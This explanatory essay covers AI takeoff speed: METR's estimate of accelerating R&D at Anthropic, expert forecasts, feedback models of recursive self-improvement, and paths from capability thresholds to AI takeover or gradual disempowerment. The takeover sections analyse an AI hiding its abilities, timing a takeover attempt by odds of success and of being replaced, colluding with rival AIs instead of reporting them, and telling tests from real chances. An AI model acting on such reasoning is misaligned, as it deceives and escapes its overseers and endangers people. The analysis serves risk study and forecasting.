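Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Globaia's chart of the Epoch index puts it at 174, a new record. That edition of the index puts GPT-4 at 122, lower than before, so its scores can't be mixed with those from earlier editions, but GPT-5 is at 150 in every edition. The record rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, or 19 a year. At 14 points a year, it would have risen by less than 18. The new model is about five months ahead of the trend since 2024. Globaia calls this a jump but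 leaves open whether it is a one-off.

A few days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, including scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models had improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. METR estimated the ratio of the newer rate to the older one at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

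The estimate varies widely. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR has two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, part of its speed since then came from catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If the rivals' older models were better tuned to these particular tests, 1.4 is too low. Outsiders cannot verify much of the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

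Here too, a jump is hard to tell from a change of slope. A company whose score rises by 29 points in a year may have doubled its pace, or it may have gained 14 points at once from a much larger model and otherwise continued at 15 a year. In the second case, the next year brings 15 points instead of 29. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models fit a single step at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. Writers at the newsletter Scheme, whom Globaia cites, think a one-time jump still fits the data as well as a self-feeding loop does. Several models from one company within a few months provide few data points, and another year of scores would help more than another analysis of these. How much of the speed-up came from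 AI doing the research is a separate question.

Developers might also agree on a better measure. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models fell over time and proposed that other companies do the same, to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity, a version of the loss, would be harder to game than a test score, and it could show early that progress had sped up or slowed down. But it would give poor warning of any one dangerous skill, since particular abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

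### What experts expect

In 2022, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that global technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty, the same as in its 2016 survey. The typical researcher therefore expected an enormous acceleration eventually, but probably not at once. The question did not mention a threshold, so someone who expected steady exponential growth could have given the same answers as someone who expected a sudden break after a decade.

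The surveys also show how unsettled such opinions are. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) summarize the 2023 survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before, while the median for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. The questionnaire told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, although Sarma and colleagues say that the later date also requires AI to be deployed across the economy. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers were responding to the wording. Rephrasing the same question moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

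The Forecasting Research Institute asks similar questions of a panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In spring 2026, assuming AGI comes before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to beat the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

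In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. AI systems did so in July 2025. This is good evidence that both groups underestimated the pace of progress, as official forecasters did with solar power. It is weak evidence for a threshold, because people who expect gains of 3 points a year will be surprised by release after release if the actual gain is a steady 15.

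Specialist forecasters have reacted strongly to METR's report. Three months before it came out, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a speed-up of this size a chance of less than 4 percent, according to Globaia. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect an AI researcher better than the best human ones in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting to a few data points, since small errors in an estimated acceleration cause large errors in a forecast date.

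He also reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. These views are compatible with Christiano's long-standing argument that progress would be continuous.

Opinion surveys can show what researchers believe and how much a question's wording affects their answers. Researchers' predictions can also be checked once the date arrives, but a survey can't show that a threshold exists. Researchers know how to build AI models, but none has seen a takeoff, so on this question they rely on the same arguments and graphs as everyone else. A poll of physicists in 1985 would likewise have given little warning of the superconductor discovered two years later.

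In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort their premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and found that 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent of pairs about the effect of AI on jobs. One host chose the guests, so the counts don't measure how common each view is among experts. Human coders checked the extracted arguments for only thirty speakers.

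The disputes about existential risk came mainly from causal claims and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, agree about what AI can do today and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects gradual development in which countermeasures keep up with each new danger, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and no second chance after a failure. Counting the experts on each side would not settle either question.

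## Models of AI that speeds up its own development

AI companies may be progressing faster because they have hired more people and bought more computers, or because AI now does part of their research. Adding staff and computers speeds up progress only as long as someone keeps paying for more of them, whereas AI that improves AI could in principle keep accelerating progress by itself. That depends on the strength of the feedback, meaning how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Epidemics and nuclear reactors involve simpler forms of feedback, and their mathematics is well understood.

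### Epidemics and nuclear piles

In Newman's example, an outbreak shrinks at 0.9 new infections per patient and grows at 1.1. At 0.9, one case leads to about ten cases in all (1/(1 − 0.9) = 10). At 1.1, the hundredth generation alone has nearly 14,000 new cases (1.1¹⁰⁰), as long as there are still enough people to infect.

Outbreaks get larger as the number of new infections per case approaches the threshold of one. The average outbreak has 10 cases at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so health officials who see increasingly large clusters have some warning. Just above the threshold, growth is slow at first. At 1.1, the tenth generation has fewer than three new cases on average, and officials could easily mistake the outbreak for one that is about to die out.

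In a nuclear pile, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of the first pile in December 1942, the factor rose smoothly past 1 to about 1.0006, so the reaction doubled every 1,155 generations. Most neutrons cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, but about 0.65 percent emerge seconds later, which lengthens the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second. The reaction doubled only about every two minutes, which gave Fermi plenty of time to shut it down. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, it would have doubled about every second. If the factor had risen above about 1.0065, the reaction could have grown without the late neutrons, too fast for anyone to react.

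### From Good to Yudkowsky

The mathematician I. J. Good applied the idea of runaway feedback to AI in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Toby Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

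"Unquestionably" was too strong, because a machine that can design a better one may make it only slightly better, and the next improvement may be much harder to find. Similarly, an infected person can infect somebody else without causing an epidemic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noting that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find.

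In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff quantified Good's argument. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years and that AI takes over the engineering. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI engineers work twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth again, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years. The model assumes that the engineers' task never gets harder, but in practice each doubling of chip performance has required more labor and money than the last.

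Yudkowsky popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" for this loop. In a 2008 essay of that name, he argued that it should either die out or explode, because only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would produce anything in between.

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because the term now has several meanings. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and a member of his team observe that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that develops its successors without human help. The difference between the first two meanings is like the difference between a disease being contagious and each case causing more than one new case.

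### The software loop

A common objection to Good's argument is that AI needs chips, and chip factories take years to build. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore asked what would happen if the number of computers stayed fixed and AI improved only the software.

In their simplest model, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, so that the second takes six and the third takes 18. The doublings then last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Ideas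 get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of AIs writing them doubles.

Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it so far doubles. They count software as twice as good when the same computers can do twice as much research with it. If R is the total effort so far, software quality is proportional to Rʳ. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, the effort it adds each year is proportional to software quality, so

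dR/dt = c × Rʳ

where c is a constant. It follows that each doubling of R takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, the tenth doubling takes 0.29 times as long as the first. With r = 0.8, it takes 3.5 times as long. The feedback threshold is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

The table shows how many times R has doubled if the first doubling takes one year.

| Years since AI took over the research | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
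|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| 7 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 17.1 |

With r = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. In reality r would fall before then, since there is a limit to what a fixed set of computers can do, however good the software is. After two years the three cases are still so close that no existing measure of AI progress could reliably distinguish them, so a developer could be past the threshold for years without knowing it. This also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that such a loop must either die out or explode, because for values of r near 1 it does neither for a long time.

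Progress can also be very fast when r is below the threshold. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.9 and software quality first doubles in three days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but the first year still brings about 30 doublings, or five years of progress at today's rate. That year would feel far more abrupt than the early years of the r = 1.2 case in the table, so forecasters need to estimate the loop's initial speed as well as r.

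Governments might also keep progress close to the threshold by tightening restrictions when AI advances too fast and relaxing them when it slows. Eth and Davidson compare this to the COVID pandemic, when imposing and lifting lockdowns kept the number of new infections per case near one for long periods in many countries.

### How long each round takes

The equation for R treats feedback as instantaneous, but a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term also used in the study of epidemics and chain reactions. He shows that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI can't reach infinite ability in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last.

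If each round takes four months and every model is ten times as good as the one before, AI becomes a thousand times better in a year. If the three rounds instead bring improvements of 10, 100 and 1,000 times, it becomes a million times better. The second case is faster than exponential growth, but the improvements still come four months apart. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely to take this form than the infinite one. It would be almost as dangerous, but developers who tested every new model would have a chance to stop after each one.

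Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to train models faster instead of making them better. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, the limit is eight months. They cite an estimate by Davidson that training time would make the path from fully automated research to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

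### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every 9 months and total effort doubles every 12.6 months, r is 1.4. This is Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software.

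| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |

Most of these are above the threshold, but only image recognition closely resembles the training of today's AI, and its range runs from below 1 to above it. Epoch AI also measured research effort only roughly, by counting the people publishing in the field and treating them all as equally productive.

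Eth and Davidson then adjust for what the data leave out. Improvements made after an AI model's main training, such as better prompts and tools, might double r, and new abilities might double it again. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while their model keeps the number of computers fixed. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI can do all the research, the number of computers stays fixed and people don't intervene.

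Each of these adjustments changes r by about a factor of two, which is more than the gap between most measured values and the threshold. The final estimate therefore depends more on judgment than on data. It still shows that an explosion is a serious possibility, since the record of software progress doesn't rule out values above 1.

### What could hold the loop back

Computing power for experiments is probably the most important bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest into experiments. A million automated researchers sharing those computers could each run very few experiments.

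Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Automated researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. But these savings help less if the useful experiments need models nearly as large as the best ones, because the best models grow as AI improves. Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until someone supplies more computers. AI research would then produce an overhang, a stock of good ideas that nobody could use yet.

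They also think it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it free cuts the total only to $50 million. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, however good the AI becomes at improving that process. An observer who measured progress during this "growth spurt" might wrongly conclude that an explosion had begun.

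Work that AI can't do yet limits the loop in a similar way. If AI does 50 percent of research tasks instantly and people can move freely to the rest, research goes twice as fast. At 95 percent it goes 20 times as fast, and at 99 percent 100 times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so research could speed up sharply even if automation is steady and feedback is weak. For the same reason, a few tasks that are hard to automate could limit the speed of all research.

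The loop could also produce AI that is brilliant at AI research but mediocre at work whose results are harder to check, such as business strategy. Tom Reed argues in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* that AI can learn to solve real problems only by working on them in the real world, which takes time. If he is right, the slow stage of an AI transition would come after AI research is automated, much as most of a supercooled drop freezes slowly after a rapid first stage.

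*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* raises a different obstacle. An AI with its own goals has a reason not to build a more capable successor, since nobody can yet ensure that the successor would share those goals. People have the same reason not to build such an AI. But this reluctance would slow development only if AI systems had goals that reached beyond their current task and could refuse to do the research. An AI that could ensure its successor shared its goals would no longer have this reason to hold back.

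More capable AI could ease some of these limits by earning more revenue, which pays for more computers and data. This economic loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building chips and power plants. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) expect that some limit would eventually turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows when. They suggest that human-level AI might lead to a series of large changes in society rather than one.

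### Mediocre self-improvement comes first

Christiano replies to the argument from self-improvement that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Even mediocre AI would speed up AI research, so people would see progress accelerate before self-improvement became strong enough to sustain itself.

In the epidemic formula, feedback that is half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself eventually doubles the effect of each improvement that people make. At 90 percent of the required strength, it multiplies the effect by ten. Feedback that strengthened gradually should therefore have large effects before it could sustain itself, just as clusters of infections grow before an epidemic.

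This is consistent with Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear pile, which gave almost no power just before it went critical. The pile was already multiplying neutrons, but it had only a few stray ones to multiply. AI research, by contrast, has thousands of people making improvements, so even moderate feedback should be visible. Yudkowsky's example would fit AI better if the strength of the feedback rose from well below the threshold to well above it within a few months, because the effects of each improvement take several rounds to build up.

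### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI development was to the threshold. Their feedback loop has three links, and it sustains itself if the strengths of the links multiply to more than one.

The first link in the loop is the return on research effort. They set it at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much AI ability rises as algorithms improve. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The last is how much each additional point speeds up research. Given the first two estimates, the loop sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

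Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey for Anthropic's report on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The threshold of 15 percent per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold (1.15¹⁶ ≈ 9.4). The team concluded that feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, but was getting stronger.

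The true figure could be well below 9 percent or above 15. The team thinks the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to the staff's own work, and research also requires computers. If staff account for a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. But averaging over all 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole gain came with the last eight points, it would average 19 percent per point, above the threshold.

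Even 9 percent would put the feedback loop at a little under 60 percent of the threshold. By the epidemic formula, progress would then eventually be more than twice as fast as it would be without feedback. In their METR note, Cunningham and his co-author say that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Later in September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to the summary by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The researchers warn that this could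 compress years of progress into months or less.

The 22 signatories do not claim that this will happen. According to the Greek technology magazine InfoCom (2026), they name limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns as possible obstacles, and those from AI companies signed in a personal capacity. Their signatures show that people inside the leading companies take the possibility seriously. But Eth and Davidson are among the 22, so the paper is not independent support for their estimates.

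### What the developers report

GovAI's summary relies partly on the developers' own figures. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI did 26 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

Both figures need caution. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Anthropic's most quoted figure is that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the company's newly accepted code in May 2026. That figure covers only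 one part of research, because someone still has to decide which programs are worth writing.

AI may also be getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much OpenAI values the help, but the share may still be small if it started very small, and it measures the resources used for research, not the results.

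The 26 percent figure also gives a rough idea of how much automation could have sped up Anthropic's research. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people could move freely to the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. The difference could come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent, but also from more staff, more computers or catching up with rivals. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to rule out a figure below two.

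Only an acceleration that continued without more people or computers would show that the feedback loop sustains itself. No leading company is testing this, because all of them keep adding both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labor, and how fast their algorithms improve. Outsiders could then estimate how much feedback contributes to the acceleration, even while companies keep adding people and computers.

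In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam doubts that the explosion has started. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models kept improving on other tests. We would expect this pattern if AI were speeding up the easily checked parts of research and leaving the hardest parts to people. The flat results don't show that AI will remain unable to do those parts, and a feedback loop held back by a few tasks could strengthen quickly once AI learned to do them.

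The AI Futures Project has moved in the opposite direction. The title of its November update, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All." The forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher, which would remove the bottleneck of work that only people can do but wouldn't guarantee an explosion. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last even if AI did all the research.

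## From a capability threshold to a takeover

An AI that had improved itself far beyond human ability would still control nothing until it used that ability against opposition. A takeover requires an AI with a goal that control would serve, and a failure by people and other AI systems to stop it. A takeover could therefore happen suddenly even if AI ability grew gradually, and might not happen at all after a jump in ability.

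### Three routes to a sudden takeover

AI ability could jump, through self-improvement or the discovery of a missing component, and leave everyone else behind before they could react. It could also rise smoothly past a threshold above which an attempt to seize control would succeed, so the attacker would gain by trying. Or an AI might want control for a long time but behave well until it expected to win, so that only its behavior changed suddenly.

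| Route | Assumption about goals | About rivals | About human defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in ability | The new system's goals conflict with ours | They are too far behind to matter | They suit only much weaker systems |
| Smooth crossing | Some AI would try once an attempt could work | They are close behind but don't stop it | They improve more slowly than AI |
| Waiting | The goal survives further training | They neither strike first nor expose the AI | They can't detect what it is hiding |

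In a smooth crossing, the threshold moves when the defenders improve, just as solar power's cost crossover moves when gas gets cheaper. Suppose the chance of a successful takeover followed the same curve as the FrontierMath scores, with defense strength in place of problem difficulty. If AI gained 14 points a year and the defenses did not improve, the chance would rise from 10 to 90 percent in a little over nine months. If the defenses gained 10 points a year, the same rise would take almost three years, and if they gained 14, the chance would not rise at all. Nobody has measured this curve, but the example shows that smooth progress in AI could raise the danger either suddenly or slowly.

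### Why an AI might wait

In Alexander's example in Astral Codex Ten, an AI's IQ doubles every six months. The AI hides its ability for the year it takes to get from 200 to 800, because people would turn it off if they knew how close it was to a decisive weapon. Whether hiding is its best strategy depends on what else could happen in that year.

Suppose an AI's takeover attempt would succeed 10 percent of the time now and 90 percent of the time in a year. If the AI has an even chance of still running with its goals intact by then, waiting gives it a 45 percent chance of success. If its developers replace their models so often that it has only a 5 percent chance of lasting the year, waiting gives it a 4.5 percent chance, and it does better to try now. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a commenter who describes such a case, in which an AI tries at 10 percent odds because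 it expects more powerful AIs to come later. Nine out of ten such attempts would fail and alert people to the danger.

The calculation changes if the AI expects its successor to share its goals, because it then loses little by being replaced. The calculation also leaves out the option of never attacking, which an AI would prefer if cooperation served its goals well enough. And the AI has to judge its chances correctly, since an overconfident one would attack too early.

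Yudkowsky argues that an AI gradually getting better at hiding could cause an abrupt change in its behavior. An AI that could conceal 95 percent of what it was doing would still expect to be caught, so it would do nothing suspicious, whereas one that was sure of concealing everything could act. Developers might earlier have seen a simpler system avoid whatever they objected to, and they would probably have been pleased. The danger would build up unseen, as it does in supercooled water, but the AI would also be trying to deceive anyone who measured it.

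### Rivals, failed attempts and ordinary growth

Gradualists reply that the leading AI would have rivals. In Alexander's example, a rival two months behind would have an IQ of about 635 on the day the leader reached 800, and one five months behind would have about 450. People could use these rivals to find weaknesses in human defenses and to watch the leader.

According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Christiano and Hanson both expect many comparably powerful systems, while Yudkowsky expects power to be concentrated in one or a few. A jump in ability would favor concentration because one project would presumably make the jump first. Smooth progress could also lead to concentration if only a few projects can afford to build the best systems. An intelligence explosion could still produce many comparable systems if progress speeds up for every project at once.

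Rival AIs protect people from a takeover only if they side with people. Several AIs with goals of their own might find it easier to bargain with each other than to report each other. This would be less likely among AIs from separate companies with different training methods than among many copies of one model.

Gradualists also expect weaker AIs to fail first. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier notes that even supporters of the *AI 2027* scenario expect several competing AIs to become more capable and power-seeking over a period of years. People would have many chances to catch them. Physical construction and official approvals would also take time.

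Yudkowsky answers, as in his objection to Christiano's doubling test, that growth may look ordinary until the end. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects steady growth, Yudkowsky expects steady growth "until we suddenly die", and the worlds they predict look the same until then. When the two men debated directly, they spent most of the time looking for a prediction on which they disagreed.

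A year without incidents is equally likely whether an AI is harmless or is hostile and successfully waiting to act, so it shouldn't change anyone's view of which of these exists. But it is evidence against an AI that is hostile and clumsy. If most hostile AIs would be clumsy at first, as gradualists think, years without incidents should be somewhat reassuring.

### Whether the argument needs a threshold

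Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that their conclusion doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff, but Collier disagrees. She points out that in the book, humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, so people would have to get its goals right without learning from mistakes. She thinks people will get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fast.

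*Contra Collier on IABIED* answers that what counts is how people's first try goes with an AI able to take over the world. They might learn something from a weaker AI that attempts a takeover and fails, but they can't try again after a stronger one has won. The commenter quoted in *A non-review* adds that the lessons might not carry over, because an AI that can't win has little incentive to turn on people, so its good behavior is poor evidence about an AI that can.

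Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore doesn't require a threshold in ability, but it still needs one in incentives, the point at which an AI would benefit from turning on people. Collier's case is strongest if the odds of success rise slowly, over many models from several companies, since some AI would then probably gamble on poor odds or misjudge its chances. Developers can also stage situations in which a weak AI wrongly believes it could get away with misbehaving, but this helps only as long as the AI can't tell the test from a real opportunity.

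### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) breaks the usual story of a fast takeoff into six conditions. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, calls a transition fast if it takes minutes to a couple of weeks, and slow if it takes months to years.

| Condition | Speed |
|---|---|
| 1. A superintelligent AI exists | None, because this is the starting point |
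| 2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or it lacks some | None, because this is also given at the start |
| 3. It acquires any missing knowledge | Fast or slow |
| 4. It turns knowledge into control of something that can cause a catastrophe | Fast or slow |
| 5. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe | Immediate, by assumption |
| 6. It uses that ability to cause the catastrophe | Fast, slow or never |

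A fast catastrophe follows if the AI exists, has or quickly gets the knowledge it needs, quickly gains control and quickly misuses that control. Luuk thinks the knowledge would come slowly whenever it required physical experiments. For example, chemists could in principle make about 10³³ drug-like molecules. However well an AI guessed which ones were promising, it would still have to make and test them, which can take years. The exceptions are when the dangerous system already exists behind a narrow barrier, or when everything happens inside computers.

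Luuk tested the argument by simulating a researcher that chooses which ideas to test, when most are useless. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the ideas is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. If β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and one idea in ten is useful, their chances are 91 and 19 percent, so the superintelligence finds useful ideas 4.8 times as fast. With these values of β, its advantage can never exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1), however rare useful ideas are. Even a researcher that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time when each test was slow, compared with 9.4 when tests took a hundredth as long.

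The ninefold limit follows from the numbers Luuk chose. Nobody has measured β for human researchers, and if it were 0.001, the limit would be 900-fold. In the model, the AI also can't invent a better experiment that settles many questions at once. The result about slow tests is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how clever the ordinary researcher is.

The simulation also shows why required approvals slow a fast researcher proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose a project takes people 90 days and an AI 10. Adding 30 days of mandatory approvals raises those times to 120 and 40 days, which cuts the AI's advantage from ninefold to threefold. It also gives the people responsible an extra month to notice what the AI is doing. Luuk therefore recommends controls such as physical keys and approval by several people, but admits that companies have a commercial incentive to remove them.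 The simulation leaves out races between competitors, which could make that incentive much stronger.

### Whether the conditions are independent

A long list of conditions can make an outcome seem unlikely. Luuk doesn't assign probabilities to the conditions, but a reader might do so and multiply them. The fifth condition holds by assumption, and the second and third can count as one, since the AI needs either to have the knowledge or to get it quickly, so four conditions remain. If each had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, all four would hold about 6 percent of the time.

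The four conditions are probably not independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust, and each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding in a fragile world and a 10 percent chance in a robust one. Each condition still has a 50 percent chance overall, but all four now hold together about 33 percent of the time. Weak security, for example, could make the world fragile in this way. Under Luuk's definitions, an AI that breaks into a protected system gains both control and access to knowledge it lacked. In computer networks, the third and fourth conditions may therefore hold or fail together.

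Strategic waiting also connects the conditions, because an AI could collect knowledge and access over several years and then use them within a day. Luuk's definition would not count this as a fast catastrophe, since the earlier steps were slow, but the people affected would experience it as sudden. Luuk says the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the risk of catastrophe is at least as high as the chance that all of them hold.

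### Losing control without a takeover attempt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control without a jump in AI ability or a power-seeking AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and content.

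If AI replaced most workers, these reasons would weaken. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less need to listen to voters. Those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth. People might get richer for a while, through investments or government payments, even as their share of the economy and their say in it shrank. In the worst case, AI businesses would eventually outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice this and still fail to stop it, because companies and countries that held back would lose to those that didn't.

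Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People organize, strike, vote and change their minds, and Jedlička thinks a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious conflict. He suggests that the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause a sudden break in society before the technology reached any threshold, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

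This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that resistance would work. A general strike has force because the country needs the strikers. Workers could keep considerable power while AI took over job after job, then lose it when AI could run the last essential services. A gradual process could therefore contain a hidden point of no return. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes a slow decline that ends abruptly, in which many small disruptions weaken society until one event triggers a catastrophe.

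### The incidents of 2026

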